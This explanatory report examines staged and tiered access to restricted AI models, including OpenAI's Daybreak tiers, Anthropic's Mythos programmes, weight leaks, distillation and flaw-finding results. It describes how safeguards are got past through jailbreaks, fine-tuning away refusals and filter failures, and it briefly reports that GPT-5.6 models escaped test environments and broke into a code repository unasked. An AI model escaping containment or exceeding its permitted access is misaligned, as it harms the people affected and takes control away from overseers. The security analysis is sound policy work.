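# Staged access to restricted AI models, and whether partial or encrypted copies stay under control

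## What staged access is and what it means to keep control of a model

Staged access means releasing an AI model to some organisations before others, or in a stronger form to some than to others. The developer, the company that trained the model, decides who may use it, either alone or together with a government. A recipient is an outside organisation that receives any form of access. In April 2026, the US developer Anthropic gave its model Mythos to a select group that included the bank JPMorgan, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In June, OpenAI restricted a new model at the request of the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

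Recipients normally use such models over the internet, and the model stays with the developer. Some organisations want a copy on their own machines instead. A developer that agrees gives up some control, and how much depends on what the recipient receives.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

Developers train a model by running a vast number of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs come close to what they want. A model often has many billions of weights. Running the model means using them in a long series of calculations that turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights in readable form and the necessary hardware can do this without the developer.

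The cost of the hardware is an obstacle, though a modest one for a large company. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta has published. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. These cost about $25,000 each, or at least $200,000 in total, not including servers and electricity. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, the model needs twice the memory and about $300,000 worth of processors.

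Anyone who holds the weights can also change them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. This typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than the original training, and NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, expects that gap to widen. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes in a language the developer neglected, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

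The developer trains such refusals into the model's weights. It also runs safeguards outside the model, with filters that check requests and answers and monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts. When the weights leave the developer's machines, the refusals go with them but the filters and monitoring do not. The new holder can then train the refusals away, possibly by accident. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance stays intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

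Even when a developer keeps the weights on its own systems, users can get round the safeguards with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and sometimes by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own interface. But the developer can still monitor how the model is used. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor their use in this way or take them back. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape any single party's control.

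### Stages and tiers

In staged release, a developer widens access over time, from few recipients or weak versions to many recipients or the full model. A developer can also sort recipients into access tiers, each with its own eligibility rules, model versions, safeguards and conditions of use. A developer can use either method without the other, though people often speak of them as one thing.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had both a staged public release and a separate tier of access for research partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the company published the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million weights in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger sizes to produce fake news and automated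 abuse. The delay gave it time to look for misuse of the smaller ones, and it found little. During the staged release, four research partners, including Cornell University, worked with the model under contract. They could use it only for approved research and could not pass it to third parties. They had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

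The schedule did not stop outsiders from rebuilding GPT-2. Students at Brown University replicated the model and published the result, partly to show that replication was feasible. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, since motivated people could rebuild it.

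Two years later the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party should choose which organisations receive early access during a staged release. Although the report calls this staging, choosing who gets access is a decision about tiers. NTIA separates the two. It describes staged release as releasing components gradually over time, so that risks can be discovered before access grows, and it treats giving access to vetted researchers but not the public as a separate choice. In NTIA's account, a developer can also vary openness by releasing weights, code, training data and documentation through different channels and under different restrictions, or by publishing a base model and then building a closed product on top of it.

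The distinction matters because stages and tiers fail in different ways. Once a readable file is out, the developer cannot go back to an earlier stage. A tier can last for years, but only while nobody takes the model outside it. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. The leak ended the staged release as well as the restriction on access.

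### From disclosure to controlled use

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) classed the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than controlled access. Limiting model size was a crude way to hold back one dangerous skill, because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, and anyone who downloaded a model could alter it. Shevlane observed that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. He proposed that developers let people use the tool without giving them the information, an approach he called structured access.

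One of Shevlane's examples is a model released with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the final piece of code that turns its calculations into words. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concluded that no level of disclosure gives people enough knowledge for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Whether missing weights are as easy to replace as missing code is a separate, harder question.

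Shevlane's idea of structured access includes models that run on the recipient's own machines, with licence keys that expire or weights that work only with a secret key. He thought this would be difficult, because the developer cannot directly watch what happens on the user's computer and the user has a file to experiment on.

Solaiman arranged the options in 2023 as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The list is useful, but staged release doesn't quite fit, because it describes a timetable while the other levels describe what people can access. She is sceptical about limiting downloads to approved users, because a developer cannot fully monitor whether they share passwords or send the weights to a colleague, but she thinks the limits still create a barrier. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*,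 object that a single spectrum suggests that risks and uses grow evenly along it. They prefer to ask which part of a model a given group gets and what the group may do with it.

In 2025, *Beyond Release* shifted attention from what developers release to what people can use in practice. People can do little with a published model if they lack the processors to run it, while a good interface can let people with few technical skills use a closed one. Hardware costs do little to help a developer keep control, because they keep out hobbyists but not the organisations most likely to ask for a copy. Compression techniques also lower those costs.

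### A bank that cannot send its data out

A hypothetical bank is not allowed to send customer records outside its own data centre, so it wants to run a restricted model on its own machines to search its software for security holes and examine suspicious payments. Such wishes are common. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank, told Reuters in July 2026 that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the local operations of US lenders. Banks want the model because it has a reputation for finding weaknesses that they can then patch, according to Cyprus Mail, which carried the interview. Banks also fear that knowledge they share with AI developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). A small in-house model, the option described in PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give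 Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026), would protect the data but would not have the restricted model's abilities.

The developer, for its part, wants to ensure that only software it has approved can use its weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* calls both demands reasonable, but they conflict. The bank and the developer can choose from four forms of access.

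- Hosted access: the bank sends requests and gets answers, and the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner runs. This bank could use it only for requests that contain no customer records.
- A limited version: a complete, working model with less ability or more refusals than the full one. The bank might get a model that finds security holes but declines to write code that exploits them. The developer can host such a version or deliver it.
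- A partial copy: a delivery in which some weights are readable or disguised, while the developer or a piece of secure hardware holds the rest. The bank's machines might do most of the calculation and call on a sealed unit for the remainder.
- An encrypted copy: all the weights, in a form that opens only where the recipient meets the developer's conditions, for instance inside a processor area that the bank's own administrators are not meant to be able to read. One open standard for this was so new in September 2026 that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips, as Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, noted.

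The obvious comparison is publishing a model's weights, which gives the public a full, readable copy. Even developers that publish weights have begun to hesitate over releasing their strongest models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open releases, has set safety conditions for future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

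### The five powers of control

"Control" is too vague to test any of these forms against, because it covers at least five separate powers and a developer can keep some while losing others.

| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding who uses the model | The developer approves the bank's security team and turns away a software reseller. |
| Overseeing what they use it for | The developer notices that someone at the bank is using the model to probe another company's network. |
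| Preventing copying | The bank runs the model every day and still cannot make a second copy that works elsewhere. |
| Preventing alteration | The bank cannot train away the model's refusals. |
| Withdrawing access | The contract ends, and the model stops working in the bank's data centre. |

A power here means something the developer can actually do, not just a right on paper. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners allowed either side to end it with 30 days' notice, but giving notice does not delete a partner's copy of the model. Contracts still deter breaches, particularly by a regulated bank with a reputation to lose, but NTIA observes that licence terms on use and redistribution can be hard to enforce.

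The powers also depend on one another. If the bank can copy the readable weights, it can run the copy unobserved, alter it, give it away and keep it after the contract ends, so a developer that loses control over copying loses the other four powers too. Losing one of the others need not have this effect, since a developer may overlook misuse on its own servers for months and still be able to close the account. Shevlane similarly argued that without controls on modification and reproduction, users will get around rules about use.

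### Reverse engineering, extension and leaks

Reverse engineering recovers the protected model's weights or produces a surrogate model, which performs about as well without having identical weights. Extension adds abilities that the developer left out, for example when a recipient trains a limited version to do what the full one does. A leak gives access or a copy to someone the developer did not approve. The three often occur together, and some cases are hard to classify.

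Suppose the bank resells its queries by letting a software firm send requests through its account. This is a leak of access, because the firm gets answers from a model it had no permission to use, but no weights have moved and the model is unchanged. It is the easiest failure to repair, because the developer can close the account once it notices.

Now suppose the bank keeps the firm out but saves the model's answers and trains its own model on them, a technique called distillation. If the new model performs about as well as the original, the bank has reverse engineered it and keeps this surrogate even if its account is closed. If the bank has only built a small program that sorts fraud alerts the way the large model did, it may have broken its contract, but it has no equivalent of the model. The difference between these outcomes is a matter of degree. Distillation can also produce an extension.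 A bank that holds a limited version on its own machines and has hosted access to the full version could train the limited version on the full version's answers until it gains the missing skill.

An employee who posts the model file on the internet, whether out of malice or carelessness, has caused a leak. Its severity depends on the kind of copy. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run a readable full copy. A limited version also works straight away, and strangers can try to extend it. With a partial copy, strangers would have to rebuild the missing piece, as the bank would, but they also lack the bank's permission to use the part that the developer holds. An encrypted copy is useless unless someone also obtains the key or reads out the weights after decryption.

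The Brown students fit none of these definitions. They worked from what OpenAI had already made public, without receiving the full GPT-2 or taking anything from anyone who had. Restrictions on recipients do not prevent that kind of replication, and the most a developer can do is publish less about how it trained the model.

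## How access tiers sort organisations and set what each one gets

A developer that admits only some organisations to a model has to decide who may apply, how to verify their identity, and whether a higher tier brings a different model or the same model with fewer refusals. It also has to set permitted uses and technical conditions, decide whether recipients may pass access on, and review access after granting it. OpenAI has published detailed rules on most of these points for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic chose a different design for its Mythos models. Both companies give recipients hosted access.

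Both companies built their tiers mainly around cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or a thief exploit it, and their requests may look the same. Developers have responded with cautious safeguards, so many defenders face high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A tier lets the developer relax those safeguards for people it has checked.

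### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 with three levels, according to CyberScoop: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with different safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks on a client's systems. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing, in which a security team tries to break into systems with the owner's permission.

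By late November any adult could apply for Blue. Only businesses could apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may hold it as an exception. Applicants describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they have in mind. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

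Individuals verify their identity online, while a large company may deal with OpenAI as an organisation. Since 1 September individuals have also had to protect their accounts with a physical security key, which stops a thief who has only the password.

Applicants have little protection against OpenAI's mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI did not let rejected applicants try again or appeal, and its support staff could not change or explain a result. Around the same time, the company corrected a fault in its verification process and removed some individual users from Blue. It apologised for the error but told those users to apply again and did not guarantee that they would get back in.

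### What Blue and Red change

What a tier brings depends on the model. These were OpenAI's settings at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
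| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

"Reduced refusals" covers two different changes, which OpenAI explained in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's system-level safeguards are filters outside the model that screen requests about cybersecurity and can block them, slow them down or send them to a different model. In the Blue tier, OpenAI removed these filters for GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. To reduce those refusals for approved users, it trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, from GPT-5.6 Sol and put it in the Red tier.

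OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of requests that are sensitive even for professionals, such as ways to bypass a login or gain an administrator's rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. For requests of this sort, switching off the filters made almost no difference because nearly all of the resistance came from the weights. The figures are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, since OpenAI chose the requests to show what Red adds.

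Red added much less skill than willingness in that generation. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known weaknesses into exploits, which are code that takes advantage of them. But it was worse at finding weaknesses and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a harder exploit test at the standard limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. All these measurements are OpenAI's own.

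### Why newer models need a higher tier

Over a few releases, OpenAI has moved reduced refusals from the Blue tier to the Red tier. Blue customers can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI must also have approved their organisation for Red. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the user must also turn on Red for the request.

OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the rule. The most plausible one is that removing the filters from a more capable model lets users do more. This would explain why Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol and Luna but not for Astra, the flagship. OpenAI's risk ratings have also risen. It rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity on its internal scale of dangerous abilities, below the top level, Critical. GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which relays a report by Channel NewsAsia.

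Another, simpler explanation is that OpenAI might start each new model in the strictest tier and relax the rule after some months of use. The table would then show only one stage of a gradual release. OpenAI has done something similar with its specialised models, opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the day it introduced GPT-6 Cyber to a smaller group. If it later moves GPT-6.1 Sol down to Blue, that would support this explanation.

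Blue customers fall further behind each time OpenAI releases a stronger model. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage to attackers, who can use published models with the refusals stripped out, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. The complaint has some merit, but how much depends on how closely the published models match those that Blue users can still run with fewer refusals.

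### The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 for a limited number of Red customers. To use it, a Red customer needs a further approval, and OpenAI must verify the customer's security setup. UA.News reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks, but at the end of November customers still needed the further approval.

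OpenAI has more reason to restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber than to its predecessor. The company claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Customers without approval therefore get a model that is less capable at most of these tasks, as well as more likely to refuse them. In OpenAI's own trials, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown weaknesses in the Firefox browser.

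Suppose the bank from the previous section has every approval and wants GPT-6 Cyber to search its payment software for holes. No customer records are involved, so hosted access is acceptable. An administrator must first enable Red for a project other than the default one in the bank's OpenAI account. The bank's software must then send its requests with that project's key, from an internet address on an agreed list (an IP allowlist). Each request must name GPT-6 Cyber as well as select Red, because selecting Red does not change the model. If the bank has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, it must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

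The allowlist limits the use of stolen keys, which are a common problem. If a thief tries to use the project's key from home, OpenAI's servers reject the request, but a thief already inside the bank's network can still get through.

Approved users must also opt in to relaxed safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they have to turn on a switch that is off by default, and software that calls the newer models directly must specify Daybreak in the request. Older models keep their earlier behaviour in products that lack the switch. The switch does little against a thief, who can also turn it on, but it prevents people from relaxing the safeguards by accident. A bank employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet gets the ordinary safeguards, as does an automated agent that nobody meant to run without them.

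### Permitted purposes, and passing access on

Daybreak users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI cannot easily enforce this through the model, which may have no reliable way to determine who owns a server it is asked to probe, so the rule depends on the customer's promise and on monitoring. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more frequent check-ins with its own systems when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA, which drew on CyberScoop's coverage.

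The models themselves can also be a source of risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into a major online code repository without being asked to. OpenAI now advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio welcomes this advice but points out that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". A developer that sells access to such a model therefore relies on customers to help control it, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers.

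Customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into their own products or let outsiders use it. The bank could not, for example, offer its business clients a security check that runs on GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI makes an exception for members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Members include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. A partner may use the models in products and services for its clients, but only the partner has access to them.

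This exception extends Daybreak well beyond the organisations that OpenAI has approved. A bank that failed to get Red could hire a partner to test its systems and receive the findings. OpenAI would then have to trust the partner to check that the client owns what it wants tested. The safeguards in these engagements "can include" identity checks, defined limits on testing, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, so they could vary considerably.

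After approval, the organisation's administrators decide which employees or projects may use Daybreak. OpenAI can end access to an individual model as well as to an account. For example, it will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told the remaining users to move to a newer model. Customers with hosted access cannot keep the old one.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

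Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving a group of technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Mythos, its most advanced model, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The first group had nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Many of them supply power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. The Financial Times named Samsung, the payment network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the new members, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

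Anthropic selected these partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much an organisation needs the model but not how carefully it will protect its access, so each organisation must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model.

A medium-sized bank would probably be too small to qualify for Project Glasswing. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for such organisations, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it announced plans to scale this up so that many more organisations could use Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks. This approach is closer to Daybreak, in which OpenAI judges an application by what the applicant wants to do. Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June, while OpenAI counted thousands of security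 professionals in Daybreak in November.

### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 to the public. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described it, essentially correctly, as the restricted model with safeguards added. Anthropic confirmed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the next versions are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through Anthropic's programmes for approved users. Its safeguards allow for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

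Anthropic also has a tier for biology. Life scientists can apply for access to advanced abilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which introduces a later version of Mythos for vetted security specialists and life scientists. Security teams apply separately and can also request advanced cybersecurity abilities on other models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The separate routes suggest that Anthropic relaxes safeguards field by field, so a virologist doesn't automatically get help with attacking software.

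Mythos has no online sign-up. Organisations apply through Anthropic or through their account managers at Amazon or Google Cloud, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide. The guide also reports that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September. If so, many of the foreign partners Anthropic invited in June did not have the newer version.

With this design, the public gets the full ability of the strongest model for most purposes, and Anthropic doesn't have to train a weaker one. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Standard and Blue customers used with different filters, but it kept separate models for Red customers.

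### Mapping access against risk

Independent evaluators, as well as customers, want access to restricted models. They test the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and some need to look inside a model to test it properly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the security risks of each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

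They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. The resulting matrix has eight types of access as rows and eight risks as columns. They rated a risk high when that type of access is a main means of carrying out the attack, medium when it helps noticeably, and low when it contributes only indirectly. The extract below shows four types of access and four risks.

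| Type of access | Stealing the model | Altering it | Getting past its safeguards | Keeping access after it should have ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Access to the machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

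Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, since even an evaluator who can only send requests could attempt distillation. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, while sending requests and seeing test results are among the least dangerous. Stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose increase almost every other risk, whatever the evaluator was allowed to do. Risk also depends on the type of information, since training data helps someone rebuild a model and test results can point them to its weak spots.

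The ratings are informed judgements, and the three researchers call them indicative. Few developers disclose incidents, and some of the threats remain hypothetical. The matrix covers evaluators of closed models but not paying customers, although the risks of stolen keys and forgotten accounts apply to both. To address these risks, the report recommends hardware security keys, tight limits on what each user can do, and credentials that expire automatically. OpenAI requires hardware security keys for individual Daybreak users, but its main help page on the programme gives no expiry date for approvals.

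The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, had earlier studied the broader question of how access to a model affects the danger it poses to society. For *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, IST spent six months holding closed meetings with developers and researchers, surveying AI companies, think tanks and universities, and interviewing experts. It then mapped categories of risk against a gradient of access, from highly restricted models to those with open weights.

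Most of the risks grew as access widened, including malicious use, failure to comply with rules, removing people from decisions, and abilities that the developer had not foreseen. IST also expected more pressure on developers to cut corners at the highest levels of access, if they believed the winner would take the whole market. The risk of reinforcing social bias rose and fell as access widened.

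IST calls its conclusions preliminary, and they are too general to decide whether a particular bank should get a particular model. Kembery and colleagues' objection to single spectrums also applies, because two recipients at the same point on a gradient can have very different kinds of access. The RUSI matrix is more useful here, because an evaluator who can read the weights and one who can only send requests to the model pose different problems that need different measures from the developer.

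### When both tiers run the same weights

The same weights process a question whether a member of the public sends it to Fable 5.1 or an approved security specialist sends it to Mythos 5.1. Software checks a record of who has approval, and Anthropic applies different safeguards to the two users as a result. All of this is on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run.

When a safeguard fails under this design, a public user gets the restricted ability at once, without stealing or training anything, because the model already has it. Getting past safeguards is the only risk that the RUSI matrix rates as high for people who can only send requests, and here the boundary between tiers depends entirely on preventing it. A failed filter on GPT-6 Sol has more limited consequences, because the user still has GPT-6 Sol and gains none of GPT-6 Cyber's additional skill.

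GPT-5.6 Sol was an intermediate case. Its filters separated Standard from Blue, but when OpenAI removed the filters, the trained refusals remained, and these accounted for nearly all the blocking of the most sensitive requests. If Fable's filters failed, how well its boundary held would depend on how many refusals Anthropic has trained into the weights Fable shares with Mythos. Training in more refusals makes the model less useful to the approved specialists.

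A mistake in the identity check is usually less serious than a weak filter on a public model, which any user can exploit. If OpenAI approves the wrong person, or a thief takes over an approved account, only the people using that account get the extra ability. Both problems are easier to repair than a leak of weights, because the developer can close the account or correct the filter for everyone, although it can't recall answers that people have already received.

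The arrangement stops working once the weights leave those servers. If Anthropic gave the bank a readable copy of Fable 5.1 to run in its own data centre, the bank would have everything in Mythos 5.1 except the external safeguards. To deliver only the public tier, Anthropic would first have to make a version whose weights lack the restricted abilities, or find a way to keep the bank from reading and changing the file.

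## The case for letting some organisations in first, and who chooses them

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as good. The case for doing this rests on five claims:

1. The model could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. The chosen recipients can use a head start to reduce that harm.
3. Equivalent ability will not be generally available before they have done so.
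4. The chosen recipients will not leak it.
5. The gain outweighs the cost to everyone left out.

The argument needs all of them. For instance, if the model is dangerous but the recipients can do nothing useful with their extra time, the developer has a reason to keep the model to itself but no reason to share it with a few selected organisations.

### How much harm the model could do

Most of the evidence that Mythos is dangerous comes from its work for defenders and testers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a flaw that the model found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model also wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both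 of the institute's simulated network attacks.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against his first point. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, though, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

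Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45 per cent, which is not unusually low. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026, or 0.2 per cent, were on the US government's list of flaws under attack. Garrity used a different list of attacks, so the comparison is rough, but attackers seem to ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. His count also covers only flaws that Anthropic or its partners found and reported, so it is poor evidence of what a criminal could do with the model.

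Attackers already do a lot with models weaker than Mythos. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which relays Anthropic's account. In November 2026 Google reported that at least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Because attacks like these don't require Mythos, restricting it can prevent only the extra harm that a stronger model would add, which is much harder to estimate.

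### What the first recipients found and fixed

Finding flaws was the easy part. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical.

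Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports far fewer fixes, with just over 9,300 patches, or about seven for every hundred flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share of flaws repaired may be higher. The partners' figures are self-reported and cover only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the 22 May figures to a security mailing list. The later figures come from the dashboard's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026).

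| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Most possible flaws never reach the maintainer who looks after the code, because someone has to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws by November and confirmed that 94 per cent were real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that check.

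Maintainers have been less impressed than the security firms. According to VulnCheck, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had by November rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

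Garrity counts 217 fixes as of November, only 15 more than in September, using a public ledger in which Anthropic logs individual findings. Over the same two months, the count of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, so his claim that repairs had almost stopped is probably wrong. The dashboard includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic, which may explain part of the difference. Even by the dashboard's count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known fix.

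Anthropic reported in May that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that had been patched, which at that point were 75 of 530. The dashboard suggests a slower pace. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches shown in November were for those reports, 967 of them (61 per cent) had no known fix after more than five months. Some will have been false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports by then, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic knowing. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

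Companies that search their own code do better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports the claim that defenders with their own engineers can use a head start. But the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so these customers made their software safer without privileged access.

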